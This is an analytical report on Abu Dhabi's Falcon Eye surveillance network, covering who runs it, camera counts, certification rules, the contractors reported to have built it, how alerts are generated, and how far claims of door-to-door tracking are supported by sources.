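# Falcon Eye: Abu Dhabi's city-wide surveillance network

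## What Falcon Eye is, who runs it and how large it is

Falcon Eye is a central surveillance system in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates. Its software sorts live video from cameras across the city and sends warnings to the police and other public bodies. The Abu Dhabi Monitoring and Control Centre (ADMCC), the government body that regulates cameras in the emirate, announced the launch on 13 July 2016. According to its press release, which Zawya published as *For a Safe Society and a Sustainable Economy* (2016), the system covers the city of Abu Dhabi, including the main islands, the international airport, and the districts of Bani Yas and Musaffah. The state news agency's report, WAM (2016), repeats the release almost word for word, so it is not a separate account.

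Abu Dhabi is the largest of the UAE's seven emirates. Dubai, another emirate, has its own police force and its own law on cameras. In 2018 Dubai Police launched a separate AI camera programme, Oyoon (Arabic for "eyes"), which writers often mention alongside Falcon Eye. *UAE AI Surveillance Model Moves from Cameras to Command Intelligence* (2026), an article from the organisers of the Milipol security trade show, also mentions them together but makes clear that they are distinct systems in different emirates. In 2019 a Dubai Police official credited Oyoon's cameras with helping to arrest 319 suspects in a year, but this figure is not evidence of Falcon Eye's results.

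Abu Dhabi had many cameras before 2016. By January 2011 the city had put at least 600 small cameras on pylons above its streets to catch reckless drivers, according to Kawach's *Abu Dhabi pursues major traffic camera project*. Police also used cameras in criminal cases. CityLab's *Why Abu Dhabi Doubled Down on CCTV Surveillance* (2016) recounts a murder in late 2014, when a woman whose clothing hid her face stabbed an American woman to death in a shopping mall and drove off with her number plates covered. Police followed her movements on CCTV and caught her within three days. In 2016 ADMCC announced a single system that joins cameras together, shows their feeds side by side and issues warnings from them.

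Five technical terms recur in accounts of how Falcon Eye works. A video management system (VMS) is software that receives, records, stores and displays the feeds of many cameras. Physical security information management (PSIM) software combines that video with other sensors and alarms and passes each incident to the agency that must act. Video analytics software detects objects, people or events in video without a person watching. Licence plate recognition reads plates from images so that an operator can look up or follow a vehicle. Facial recognition compares a face in an image with stored faces to find a likely match. FLIR, which supplied Falcon Eye's VMS, mentions all five in a case study of the project, but it describes the cameras as having "video analytics and/or facial recognition capabilities", which leaves unclear how many can match faces.

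### Who runs it

ADMCC runs Falcon Eye, and Abu Dhabi Police is its most prominent user. Accounts often, and understandably, confuse the two.

The emirate's Executive Council set up the centre under Law No. 5 of 2011. *Watching the Watchmen*, by the lawyer Fawcett (2016), describes the two aims the law gave it. The first is to manage and use monitoring devices in vital places and in public and private establishments, and to analyse their data to prevent crime, find offenders and preserve public order. The second is to keep those devices working and compatible with each other. The centre therefore regulates who may install a camera and also operates its own surveillance system. In the launch release, ADMCC said it was also supervising Falcon Eye's geographic expansion and looking for more partner agencies to use it.

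In 2016 Major General Mohammed Khalfan Al Romaithi was both commander-in-chief of Abu Dhabi Police and chairman of ADMCC's board, while a director general, Saeed Saif Al Neyadi, headed the centre. The federal government's website, u.ae, lists Falcon Eye among the Interior Ministry's technologies and describes it as a system that Abu Dhabi Police uses. That is compatible with ADMCC running it, but a reader could easily think that the police own it.

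Police were in charge of security at the Formula One Grand Prix in November 2016, both at the circuit and in the surrounding city. ADMCC merged data from cameras, plate readers and other sensors and supplied it to several operations areas, according to its technology director, Khalfan Al Hassani, in Computer Weekly's *Abu Dhabi uses surveillance tech to protect Grand Prix* (2017). He said the centre provides "the platform, tools and data", and the appropriate authorities deal with the crisis. Al Neyadi described a similar division of roles later that year in Computer Weekly's *ADMCC monitors Abu Dhabi with Cisco technology* (2017), when he spoke of the centre's ability to help law enforcement. Both men were describing their own organisation, but neither had an obvious reason to understate its role.

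ADMCC also works with agencies that have no role in policing crime. The emirate's economic development department, ADDED, runs a control room that it set up in cooperation with the centre, and uses live cameras there to inspect shops remotely. This does not prove that the control room uses Falcon Eye.

ADMCC's place in government has become more national since the launch. The emirate government's press office, in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Monitoring and Control Centre*, now describes the centre as "Part of the Supreme Council for National Security", without giving a date for the change. A wider remit would fit with the Monitoring and Control Centre's *Manual of Standards For Surveillance Devices* (2023), which applies in every emirate and leaves some choices, such as how long to store video, to the authorities in each. (Many sources drop "Abu Dhabi" from the centre's name and shorten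 it to MCC.)

The police commander has also changed. Aletihad's *His Excellency Major General Ahmed Saif bin Zaitoon Al Muhairi reviews progress* (2026) identifies Al Muhairi as commander in March 2026. Al Romaithi both commanded the police and chaired the centre ten years earlier, but that does not show who chairs the centre today.

Abu Dhabi Police has a Safe City department, which might be the police's part of Falcon Eye or might run a parallel system. "Safe City" is a general name for programmes that join a city's cameras, sensors and agencies on one platform, and FLIR applies it to Falcon Eye itself. The newspaper report *شرطة أبوظبي تستعرض منظومة المدينة الآمنة* (Al Bayan, 2 November 2026) says that the department received a delegation from the local public prosecutor's office, and that officers explained how their "safe city system" works and how its data supports decisions. It mentions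 neither Falcon Eye nor ADMCC. A parallel system is plausible because the police have had their own integration project. According to Security Buyer's *CNL’s IPSecurityCenter™ selected for the Abu Dhabi Police*, a contractor chose a PSIM product for police headquarters to bring the force's many separate video systems into a single view.

The police and the centre still present themselves as two bodies. Ata's *Abu Dhabi Police urge residents to follow home surveillance camera rules* describes them as partners in a public campaign about home cameras.

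### How large it is

ADMCC gave no exact number of cameras at the launch. It said in its release that "thousands of cameras" across the city, and thousands more at vital facilities and buildings in the emirate, were linked to Falcon Eye. This is the only official description of the system's size that names Falcon Eye.

The figure most writers repeat, "over 45,000 sensors spread across the Emirate", comes from a case study by the supplier, FLIR. FLIR says ADMCC's system draws on these sensors and combines plate recognition, facial recognition, analytics and video management. The company was advertising its product, but it quotes two named ADMCC officials, and the centre presumably saw the text. FLIR does not break the total down by type. The sensors may include cameras, but Al Hassani distinguishes between the two in describing the Grand Prix, so the case study does not support a figure of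 "45,000 cameras".

The 45,000 figure is also old. The case study mentions an award from 2018, and a time stamp on FLIR's text in the trade press points to August 2019. Milipol repeated the figure in September 2026 to describe the current network. It may still be accurate, but Milipol did not provide a new count.

The largest figure comes from an unnamed ADMCC official, who told Khaleej Times that there were "301,798 certified cameras installed at 7,029 entities in Abu Dhabi", or about 43 per entity. The article is undated but was online by 2024. An undated rewrite in The Filipino Times is headlined *Abu Dhabi Police install 300,000 CCTV cameras at 7,000 locations*, but the official did not say that the police had installed the cameras. He was describing ADMCC-approved cameras at businesses, buildings and public bodies.

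FLIR's total covers equipment that feeds a common platform, while the official's total covers all approved equipment, including any whose footage never leaves the building. The figure of 300,000 cameras is therefore the wrong one to use for the size of Falcon Eye. Adding the two totals would probably count some cameras twice, because the launch release said that thousands of cameras in buildings were on the Falcon Eye network, and the law requires such cameras to be approved.

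The figures of "thousands" in 2016, then 45,000, then 301,798 can't be used to measure how much Falcon Eye has grown, because the unit changes from one figure to the next and the last has no firm date. The system may well have grown, since Computer Weekly reported in 2017 that an expansion was under way.

### How a private camera gets its certificate

According to Fawcett, the 2011 law and its regulations require cameras at many premises in Abu Dhabi, including hotels, banks, shopping centres, fuel stations, jewellery shops, hospitals, schools, universities and commercial buildings. The regulations also require cameras in front of all doors and lifts and on all stairs, including emergency stairs.

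Owners also need ADMCC's approval to run cameras, even if the law requires them to have cameras, as it does for banks. Running cameras without approval can bring up to two years in prison, a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 dirhams, or both, and the centre may confiscate the equipment. Fawcett was writing in April 2016, and the launch release three months later still included plans to "oblige public and private buildings and facilities" to install monitoring systems, which probably meant extending the existing duty.

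The official who spoke to Khaleej Times said the centre's staff inspect a facility before approval, suggest where the cameras should go, and help with equipment, costs and problems with contractors. The centre then issues the permit. The standards also apply in Abu Dhabi's financial free zone, which has its own legal jurisdiction. Under an agreement between the centre and the zone's authority, ADGM, establishments there follow ADMCC's criteria and the two bodies exchange compliance reports (ADGM, 2018).

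The 2023 manual sets out what an approved system looks like. Cameras need a resolution of at least 1920 by 1080 pixels, and the sharpness required depends on the purpose:

- 500 pixels per metre to identify an unknown person at an entrance
- 125 to tell one person from another, known person, which the manual calls the "recognition level"
- 30 to detect that something is moving

"Recognition" here is a standard of picture quality, which a camera can meet without facial recognition software. The official in Khaleej Times who talks of cameras that help to identify people "through face recognition" may therefore not have meant such software. The manual also bans hidden cameras and requires signs in Arabic, English and Urdu warning people of cameras.

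Other rules in the manual make it easy to connect a certified camera live to Falcon Eye later, but do not themselves create that connection. The recorder must be of a type the authorities have approved, be able to exchange data with their systems, and have a port for connecting to another network. The owner may not connect the system through the internet without permission, and normally keeps the recordings on site for at least 30 days in most government offices, 90 in residential and commercial buildings, and 180 in hotels, banks and shopping malls.

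The authorities can obtain footage without a live link. Fawcett notes that ADMCC may ask an owner for a copy of a recording and give it to the courts, the police or the security services. This slower route may be the only one used for a large share of the 301,798 cameras. ADMCC said at the launch that some buildings send live video to Falcon Eye, but it has never given an exact number.

On 16 November 2026, ADMCC and its partners began a campaign whose Arabic name translates roughly as "Reassuring Vision". Aletihad's *مركز المتابعة والتحكم يطلق «رؤية مطمئنة» في أبوظبي* (2026) reports that the campaign runs until 15 November 2027 and aims to bring residential buildings, residential compounds and commercial buildings in the emirate into line with a national guide for visual surveillance systems. The guide may be the 2023 manual, which covers the same kinds of building, but it could equally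 be a newer edition. If the campaign works, the number of certified cameras should rise, though this would not necessarily add any feeds to Falcon Eye.

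## The companies and contracts behind the system

ADMCC did not name the builder of Falcon Eye when it launched the system in 2016. Journalists have traced the work to AGT International, a Zurich security company owned by the Israeli businessman Mati Kochavi, and to two Emirati partners, Advanced Integrated Systems (AIS) and Advanced Technical Solutions (ATS). AGT did a lot of security work in the UAE from about 2007, but its best-documented contracts were for borders and oil sites. Later writers have often given the value of those contracts as the price of the city's cameras.

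### Borders and oil sites

Kochavi made a fortune in property and went into security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He founded AGT in 2007, according to CTech's *Mati Kochavi* (2021), a profile on the English-language site of the Israeli business daily Calcalist.

In March 2008 AGT was still willing to talk about its Emirati business. Its senior representative Garry Lenz said in an interview at an Abu Dhabi trade fair, reported in *AGT wins two government security contracts* (Hoath, 2008), that the company had two projects with the headquarters of the UAE Armed Forces. One was a fence with sensors along the western and southern borders, which was almost complete. The other would protect 15 oilfields and other strategic sites, on land and offshore, mostly in the west of Abu Dhabi emirate. Lenz put the cost at "hundreds of millions of US dollars" and did not mention a city contract.

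At the same fair, AIS announced its own border contract, worth 271 million dirhams (about $74 million). Emirates 24|7 described AGT as a partner of AIS, so the contract may be part of the same border scheme.

Most accounts start from a contract that also dates from 2008, worth 3 billion dirhams ($816 million) and meant to "protect all the vital facilities within the emirate of Abu Dhabi". Middle East Eye's *Falcon Eye*, the 2015 investigation that tied AGT to the surveillance system, takes both the value and the purpose from the Arabic newspaper al-Ittihad. "Vital facilities" probably meant mostly oil and gas installations. In 2007 the Abu Dhabi government had created the Critical National Infrastructure Authority (CNIA) to guard such places, and in March 2008 CNIA was about to award a major contract. Four years later the newsletter Intelligence Online described an AGT contract with CNIA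 for cameras, electronic fences and sensors at oil fields and strategic infrastructure. It gave the value as $800 million, according to Middle East Eye's *Secret flight linking Israel to the UAE reveals 'open secret' of collaboration*. The price and purpose are so close that this is probably the same contract. Lenz's 15 sites may be part of it too, although he named the armed forces as the customer.

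CNIA continued to buy from AIS. In February 2009 it signed two agreements worth 767 million dirhams (Emirates News Agency, 2009). The agreements covered training for armed response teams and command-centre staff, but not street cameras.

These early deals also explain why some writers date AGT's work from 2007 and others from 2008. Hundreds of kilometres of border fence were standing by March 2008, so the company had presumably started in 2007. The facilities contract came later, from a different customer.

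### The city contract

In February 2011 Khaleej Times reported three deals worth $600 million to supply local law enforcement agencies with sensors "integrated into one command and control system". That description is much closer to Falcon Eye than anything in the 2008 contracts. Middle East Eye treats the deals as the purchase of the system and attributes them to AIS, ATS and AGT together, though it acknowledges that Khaleej Times did not mention AGT.

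AGT needed local partners to comply with UAE law. AIS was the larger presence, and its chief executive, Khalfan al-Shamsi, said in 2012 that it held 80 percent of the national security market. ATS described itself as a telecoms contractor for the oil and gas industry. The two shared a floor of an Abu Dhabi office tower, and an anonymous business source told Middle East Eye that AGT also ran its UAE operations from there.

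Hassan al-Taffaq, an AIS programme manager, wrote on his LinkedIn profile that he had worked on a city-wide camera project since 2010 and that its delivery date was 22 March 2013. ADMCC announced Falcon Eye more than three years later, but the whole project was not necessarily late. In FLIR's case study from about 2018 or 2019, ADMCC's technology director says that FLIR's video software had served the centre "for the past six years". The centre was therefore already using a version of that software in 2012 or 2013, and the launch in July 2016 may have been the public unveiling of a system that had been partly running for some time.

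### Logic Industries and its flights

Much of AGT's engineering took place in Israel, at another Kochavi company called Logic Industries. Its chairman was Amos Malka, a former head of Israeli military intelligence. *Cyber, defense and water projects* (Hazani, 2020) reports that AGT passed the 2008 contract for oil sites and land borders to Logic as a subcontractor. The fullest account of the arrangement is a Bloomberg Businessweek article, *How Do Israel's Tech Firms Do Business in Saudi Arabia?* (Ferziger and Waldman, 2017), which draws on interviews with former Kochavi employees. It describes Logic as the technical centre of an operation that Kochavi nominally ran from Switzerland and the United States. AGT's analysis software, code-named Wisdom, processed images and data from the cameras and sensors.

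Logic's engineers commuted by charter plane. In December 2014 Haaretz's *Secret flight operating between Israel and Gulf state* reported that a plane was flying regularly between Tel Aviv and an unnamed Gulf state. Later that month Middle East Eye identified the destination as Abu Dhabi, using public flight data to track an Airbus A319 from the Swiss airline PrivatAir. The plane made the trip up to twice a week, stopping briefly in Amman. PrivatAir would not name its client and AGT would not comment, but Middle East Eye's business source later said the client was Kochavi.

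Ferziger and Waldman's interviewees remembered dozens of engineers flying on an all-white Boeing 737 that stopped in Cyprus or Jordan. CTech's *Friendly adversaries* (2020) reports that 50 Israelis flew to Dubai each week on private jets. The accounts disagree on the aircraft and the city, but PrivatAir acquired the Airbus only in March 2014, so Logic could well have used other planes before then.

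Logic shrank quickly as the work ran out. It had 850 employees in November 2013, when Globes' *IT security co Logic Industries to fire 100* (2013) reported a first round of cuts. In February 2015 it decided to dismiss 250 of the remaining 600. Globes (2015) reported that by May it had decided to lay off another 270 and close at the end of the year, because it was about to finish its main project for "a country in the Persian Gulf". Delivery was due within two months, about a year before ADMCC announced Falcon Eye. The timing is consistent with the project being Falcon Eye, but equally consistent with it being a border or coastal system.

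### Why the companies kept quiet

The UAE had no diplomatic relations with Israel until 2020, officially barred Israeli citizens from entering, and said publicly that trade would have to wait for peace with the Palestinians. Israeli companies sold there anyway, through subsidiaries in Europe or the United States. *Even Without Diplomatic Ties, Here’s How 200 Israeli Companies Are Already Doing* (Milman, 2020) describes a software firm whose customer, the government of Dubai, knew it was Israeli but insisted on an invoice from an American company.

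Kochavi's customers knew as well. Ferziger and Waldman write that he did not hide where his technology and staff came from, and that Emirati leaders had no objection so long as the contractors were not domiciled in Israel. The secrecy was mainly for the benefit of the public. Engineers in Abu Dhabi used false names, stayed out of restaurants and called Israel "C country". (Emirati intelligence officials, who were in on it, addressed some of them by the names of characters from the television series *Lost*.)

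Israel's military censor can block articles it considers harmful to national security. Middle East Eye thought this was probably why Haaretz did not name Abu Dhabi as Logic's client.

People began to talk about the trade after Israel and the UAE announced diplomatic relations on 13 August 2020, and Calcalist published both of its accounts within a week. The trade is now fairly open. Semafor's *Israel’s largest defense firm discussed sales to UAE* (2026) reports that several Israeli defence companies have Emirati offices or joint ventures. Campaigners have emphasised the Israeli link, which is a separate matter from what the system can do.

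### The drones that Israel would not release

AGT's relations with Abu Dhabi suffered from a dispute over drones. According to Middle East Eye, Abu Dhabi paid a $70 million advance for the drones, and in 2011 Israel's defence ministry refused to let AGT deliver them. The $70 million figure comes from Intelligence Online. A source told Middle East Eye that Israel feared the technology would leak to others.

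Other reports confirm the dispute, but not AGT's part in it. Axios' *The secret drone deal that created an Israel-UAE rift* (2019) relies on former American and Israeli officials, of whom it names only Dan Shapiro, who handled the Middle East at the US National Security Council. They said a private Israeli company, which Axios does not identify, agreed to sell drones to the UAE and received a down payment of tens of millions of dollars. Israel's defence ministry then refused a licence, partly because the United States had reservations. The officials date the deal's failure to 2009. The manufacturer was probably Aeronautics, since FlightGlobal's *Israeli defence ministry blocks unmanned Dominator sale to Abu Dhabi* names that company's Dominator XP as the aircraft. AGT could have been the intermediary.

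The accounts also differ on how the affair ended. The officials who spoke to Axios said the two sides settled after about two years of talks, with the company returning part of the money and letting the UAE spend the rest on other military equipment. In 2015 Middle East Eye's source said the dispute was ongoing and had caused the layoffs at Logic. Logic told Haaretz that a key project was ending, and its closure a few months later makes that the more convincing explanation.

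### Did AGT build Falcon Eye?

David Weeks, a former vice-president of operations at AIS and AGT, says on his LinkedIn profile that he directed the "Abu Dhabi City Surveillance project", which covered more than 500 cameras and other optical systems, plate readers and a command centre. He left in July 2008, so AIS and AGT were probably working on city surveillance by then, either as a first stage of Falcon Eye or as a smaller project that came before it. Middle East Eye says the profile "confirmed" AGT's involvement in the project behind the 2011 deals, but it can't, because Weeks left two and a half years before Khaleej Times reported those deals. Al-Taffaq's profile is better evidence for the later project, but he worked for AIS.

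The remaining evidence comes from anonymous sources. One good reason to take them seriously is that Middle East Eye was using the name Falcon Eye more than a year before ADMCC announced it. Its source also described cameras on roads and in buildings feeding one central system, much as ADMCC would in 2016. Evidently someone who knew the project had talked, which makes the claim about AGT more credible, though the source could have been right about the system and wrong about who had which contract.

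When Falcon Eye launched, Middle East Eye's *Abu Dhabi announces launch of Israeli-installed mass surveillance system* stated as fact that AGT had won the $600 million contract in 2011, but offered no new evidence.

Ferziger and Waldman provide stronger support because they interviewed former employees. They report that between 2007 and 2015 AGT installed thousands of cameras, sensors and plate readers along the country's 620-mile border and throughout Abu Dhabi. They also credit AGT's network with identifying the suspect in the 2014 shopping-mall murder within a day. If so, the network was handling footage from the city well before Falcon Eye launched, though they never use that name. An undated recruitment notice on GulfTalent, posted under "ATS International", also lists "safe city" alongside oil-site and border protection among an unnamed security company's UAE projects, but it is unclear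 whether ATS International is the same firm as AGT's partner.

AGT probably built much of the camera network that became Falcon Eye. The evidence comes from press reports, and neither ADMCC nor AGT has confirmed it in any of them.

### What the billions paid for

The $6 billion often given as the cost of a "smart city" was originally Ferziger and Waldman's figure for all the security infrastructure that Kochavi's companies installed in the UAE, including at the border. Five years later, Ferziger's *UAE-Israel cyber intelligence firm grows with its perch in the Gulf* (2022) valued a 2008 "smart city" contract for cameras, electronic fences and sensors at about $6 billion over seven years. Ferziger worked on both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first, and the fences make it unlikely that all the money was spent on the city. The Electronic Intifada (2019) also reports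 a $6 billion smart-city deal, but dates it to 2007 and says it was between AGT and AIS.

Larger totals are in circulation too:

- More than $7 billion since 2008 for Logic and AGT, including cameras and sensors, which Middle East Monitor (2020) takes from the Israeli business paper TheMarker.
- $8 billion for Logic, which CTech says covered surveillance planes, coastal protection, land borders and a national command network.

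The second figure may include contracts outside the UAE. Middle East Eye cites a 2013 report that AGT was managing contracts worth $8 billion across five continents, and the second figure could have the same origin.

These totals overlap, so adding them together would count some contracts twice. They probably include smaller contracts that reporters have described separately, such as the sale of two spy planes for the Emirati armed forces. The New Arab puts the plane deals at $846 million, citing a Haaretz investigation of leaked documents. The 2008 facilities contract, the 2011 deals and the planes come to about $2.3 billion, which leaves most of the $6 billion without a published breakdown. Only the $600 million from 2011 is clearly connected to a system for local police, and it may not be the full cost of Falcon Eye.

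### Which suppliers have spoken for themselves

DIMSE, a database of Israeli military and security exports, lists a different contractor. According to the database, the UAE hired 4D Security Solutions, an American firm, in 2007, Logic supplied crucial technology, and the project became Falcon Eye in 2016. 4D was another Kochavi company. Ferziger and Waldman mention its work at New York's airports and a joint bid with AGT in Saudi Arabia, but they name AGT as the installer in the UAE. The evidence for AGT is stronger, since its representative announced Emirati contracts in 2008. 4D may have had a smaller role, or a later writer may have confused two firms with the same founder.

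FLIR is the only one of these suppliers to have named Falcon Eye in its own publicity. Computer Weekly has also reported the centre's use of Cisco technology. AGT has confirmed work on the borders and at 15 strategic sites, and AIS has announced its border and CNIA contracts. Al-Taffaq's profile includes a statement by an AIS employee that the firm worked on a city-wide camera system, but press reports are the only source for the roles of AGT, ATS, Logic and 4D in Falcon Eye. Kochavi declined to comment to Bloomberg Businessweek.

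## From camera feed to police alert

Most of what outsiders know about how Falcon Eye works comes from the organisations that promoted it. FLIR described the video software, Cisco the data centre, and ADMCC the warnings the system produces. None of them had much reason to discuss faults. The Monitoring and Control Centre's 2023 manual for cameras at regulated premises is a better guide to those. It does not mention Falcon Eye, but street cameras and plate readers fail in much the same ways as the equipment it covers.

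### From the camera to the patrol

A driver who stops on the hard shoulder of a main road commits one of the offences ADMCC said the system would catch. A camera films the scene and sends it over a network as compressed video. A camera with a dirty lens or too little light is harder to notice than a dead one because it keeps sending pictures, even though they are unusable, so the manual calls for regular cleaning and built-in infrared.

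A plate reader also sends pictures, along with a short text record of the plate's number, issuing authority, code, colour and category. The manual requires these readers to detect at least 99 percent of vehicles and to read at least 95 percent of Gulf plates correctly, day and night. If the second figure applies only to detected vehicles, a reader at those minimums would produce a correct record for about 94 in every 100 vehicles. On a road that carries 50,000 vehicles a day, roughly 3,000 records would be missing or wrong. Misread plates are more serious than missed cars because they may point to somebody else's car. New plate designs also cause problems, and suppliers have 90 days to bring their readers up to standard on them.

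The reader must also report faults, such as a stopped camera, a network failure or a drop in reading accuracy. These are all minimum requirements for premises such as fuel stations, so they do not show how well Falcon Eye's own readers perform.

The video feeds and plate records then go to a data centre, which provides the computing power for everything that follows. Cisco announced at a Dubai trade fair in 2017 that its Unified Computing System servers would support the expansion of Falcon Eye. According to Security MEA's *Cisco powers Abu Dhabi’s Falcon Eye*, the design supports virtualisation, which lets one physical machine run several separate virtual servers. Operators can then add capacity, or move a job off a failing machine, without rebuilding the system. A cut cable can black out all the cameras behind it, and an intruder in the data centre could reach far more than one camera.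 Cisco was supplying protection against malware and unauthorised access, though it described part of that work as unfinished.

The streams then go to FLIR's United VMS. FLIR says ADMCC upgraded to a newer version in June 2017, with one of the company's engineers on site. The software accepts cameras from different manufacturers through a common standard, ONVIF Profile S, and spreads the work over many servers. If one server crashes, another should take over the recording. ADMCC's technology director, Khalfan Al Hassani, praised this feature but gave no figures for how often the system goes down. The manual also requires recorders to keep the correct time. If two cameras' clocks differ, an investigator may get a car's route or speed wrong.

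The recordings are useful even if they never trigger a warning. Fawcett notes that a party to a court case can ask the court to obtain information from the centre about an event in an area the centre monitors.

Video analytics software has to detect the stopped car. ADMCC's launch release, published by Zawya, describes analysis at a data centre, while FLIR says ADMCC also wanted its new software to work with "analytics at the edge", meaning analysis inside the camera. Neither source explains the method. Typical software of this kind separates the car from the background, checks whether it is inside a zone that an operator has drawn around the hard shoulder, and starts a timer. If the car stays too long, the software produces an event with a time, a place and a clip. A lorry can hide the car, and a shadow can look like one. A breakdown also looks much like illegal parking, so a person has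 to check.

ADMCC's own PSIM software then turns the event into an incident for a particular agency. Security MEA reports that each agency has functions tailored to its role. The stopped car would presumably go to the traffic police, and a pile of rubbish to the municipality. The software can send an incident to the wrong agency, or send the same one more than once because several cameras recorded it, and operators who get too many of these warnings learn to ignore them.

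The agency decides what to do, and it may have no patrol nearby. ADMCC, FLIR and Cisco gave no response times in these announcements, so it is unclear how much the software speeds up a patrol's arrival.

### Why the system needs software

If all 45,000 sensors FLIR counts were cameras, and each person watched 25 feeds at once, which is more than most people could watch carefully, each shift would need 1,800 people. Three shifts a day would need 5,400, plus extra staff to cover days off.

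Software reduces the job to checking the events it flags. The remaining work depends on how often the software is wrong, and small error rates can be misleading. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Falcon Eye.

Suppose software checks one million faces in a day against a list of wanted people. Twenty of those faces belong to people on the list, and the software finds 18 of them. Even at a rate of only one false match in every 10,000 checks, it also produces about 100 false alerts. Operators therefore receive about 118 alerts, of which 18, or about 15 percent, are correct.

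The result changes a great deal with the false match rate:

| False matches | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 18 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 18 | 64% |

The table makes the last row look better than it is, because setting the software to be stricter reduces false matches but usually misses more of the wanted people. A longer list of wanted people also makes each passer-by more likely to resemble somebody on it.

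Such a system can still be useful with a 15 percent success rate. If an operator takes two minutes to compare each pair of pictures, checking 118 alerts takes about four hours. If patrols act on alerts without that check, they could stop 100 innocent people a day.

ADMCC's launch release and the FLIR and Cisco announcements do not include an accuracy figure for Falcon Eye. The closest official figure is the manual's 95 percent accuracy requirement for plates, which applies to other people's equipment. The manual has no equivalent requirement for faces.

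The police have explained in more detail how face alerts work in their patrol cars. In Biometric Update's *Abu Dhabi police upgrade patrol cars with live biometric facial recognition*, an officer says that a "smart bar" on the roof sends images to a server in the central operations department. The server compares them with the police watch list and notifies officers of a match. The force planned to convert five to ten cars at a time. Abu Dhabi Police (2021) later exhibited the "Smart Patrol", which had facial recognition and a system for spotting wanted vehicles. Neither account mentions Falcon Eye.

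### What ADMCC said the system would do

Most of the uses ADMCC announced in 2016 concerned roads. The system would catch drivers who used the hard shoulder, parked illegally or otherwise misused the road. It would help agencies deal with accidents as they happened and manage junctions so that traffic moved better at peak hours. ADMCC said the bodies that monitor traffic would benefit most.

It also said the system would watch how people behave in public, including whether they keep the city clean and whether they gather in "non-dedicated areas". ADMCC did not say how many people make an assembly or which areas are "dedicated". Software can count people in a zone fairly easily, but it can't tell a protest from a bus queue without further rules, and those rules affect people's rights. The release also lists security planning for big events, emergencies and natural disasters.

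ADMCC did not mention facial recognition at the launch, but FLIR did later. The UAE Government's *Maintaining safety and security*, on the federal website, has a short entry on Falcon Eye that covers only the traffic and accident uses. The entry closely follows the wording of the 2016 release and is probably just a shortened version of it, so its omission of monitoring assemblies is weak evidence that ADMCC has given up the practice.

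### Has it worked?

There is very little evidence on whether Falcon Eye's warnings work. The shopping-mall murder that CityLab describes happened about a year and a half before the launch, so it does not show that they do, even if some of the cameras later became part of the system. The killer's face and number plates were also covered, which would have defeated facial recognition and plate readers.

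Al Hassani told FLIR that the video platform had helped the city "to be ranked the 'Safest City in the World'". He did not name the ranking, but he probably meant the one by Numbeo, a website that collects its data from the public. Abu Dhabi came first in January 2021 for the fifth year in a row, according to Gulf News' *How an AI-powered system helps Abu Dhabi rank among the safest cities*. The run therefore began in 2017, only months after the launch. A city can also be safe for reasons other than its cameras.

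The announcements by ADMCC and its suppliers do not give a count of arrests, fines or accidents for Falcon Eye. Dubai Police have published a figure for their own programme, 319 arrests, which Gulf News' *How Dubai's AI cameras helped arrest 319 suspects last year* attributes to automatic facial recognition. That figure doesn't show how many false alerts the system also produced, or how many of the suspects police would have caught without it.

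### Does it follow everyone from door to door?

In early 2015 an anonymous source close to the project told Middle East Eye that "every person is monitored from the moment they leave their doorstep" until they return. The source added that the system records, analyses and archives people's work, social and behavioural patterns. To track everybody this way, ADMCC would need cameras with almost no gaps between them, a way to recognise the same person from one camera to the next, and a record of each person's movements.

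The claim about coverage is less far-fetched than it sounds. FLIR advertises "full, uninterrupted coverage of the city", but this is publicity for software that links public cameras, and it does not prove that they cover every pavement. The 2023 manual requires cameras in the corridors of all floors of residential buildings, so a resident of a compliant block may pass one within a few steps of the front door. But those recordings normally stay in the building. An ADMCC official quoted in Khaleej Times' *300000 CCTVs installed in 7000 locations in Abu Dhabi* described certified cameras as "crucial evidence" after an incident, which is a different use from live tracking.

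Recognition is harder, but FLIR confirms that the network has thousands of plate readers, so following a car is realistic. AGT also said that it and a German research institute had built a "usable prototype" for tracking vehicles automatically, although Middle East Eye could not establish whether anyone used it in Abu Dhabi. Following people on foot depends on how many cameras can match faces, which FLIR leaves unclear. If few can, the software would quickly lose most pedestrians.

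ADMCC said in 2016 that it wanted to link its data centres with outside databases and analyse the result with "big data technologies". That fits part of the source's account of a store of movements, but ADMCC's stated aim was to produce reports and statistics for running public services, and it did not mention keeping a file on each resident.

The authorities could probably reconstruct much of one person's day, especially if that person drove. The claim that every resident is tracked automatically depends on one unnamed person, and the suppliers do not confirm it.

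### The police's newer AI

Abu Dhabi Police have added a good deal of AI since 2016, mostly under the name Safe City. The project's head told Gulf News in 2021 that it had started three years earlier and covered 85 percent of the emirate's infrastructure. It combined cameras, plate readers and facial recognition, closely monitored more than 250,000 registered cars, and used past data to decide where to send patrols. He said it had reduced traffic incidents and deaths, but gave no figures. His description sounds very much like Falcon Eye, but the start date he gave is two years after Falcon Eye's, and the article does not mention it.

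Abu Dhabi Police's *Local Officials visit ADP Safe City Center* (2021) describes how the system handles traffic offences, from detection to penalty. Roadside towers detect speeding, tailgating, driving on the hard shoulder and expired registration, and the system issues violations automatically. Software also ranks drivers by risk, based on how dangerous their current offence is and their offences over the past year. Risky drivers get a text message warning, and the Traffic Directorate summons those who offend again.

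On 28 July 2025, Aletihad's *Presight and Abu Dhabi Police to drive AI-enabled law enforcement* (2025) announced an agreement between the police and Presight, an AI and data analytics company whose vice-chairman sits on the emirate's Executive Council. They would develop tools for crime prevention, live threat detection, digital forensics and prediction, based on Presight's AI-Policing Suite.

The figure of "over 150 AI models" comes from a Presight executive, Mohammed AlMheiri, in Khaleej Times' *AI to help Abu Dhabi Police detect traffic violations, security threats* (2025). It describes one part of the product suite, a platform that searches records, profiles people, maps their relationships and predicts where crime will occur. AlMheiri did not say how many of the models the police would use. Other parts of the suite detect traffic offences, help detectives through a chatbot, and detect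 the sounds of gunshots, breaking glass and cries for help. Deployment was to come in phases. The partners had not yet decided how to measure success, but AlMheiri expected them to look at response times, crime rates and the accuracy of threat detection.

Neither article mentions Falcon Eye or ADMCC. Presight's suite is designed to combine data from many sources, so it could use Falcon Eye's feeds, but no source confirms that it does.

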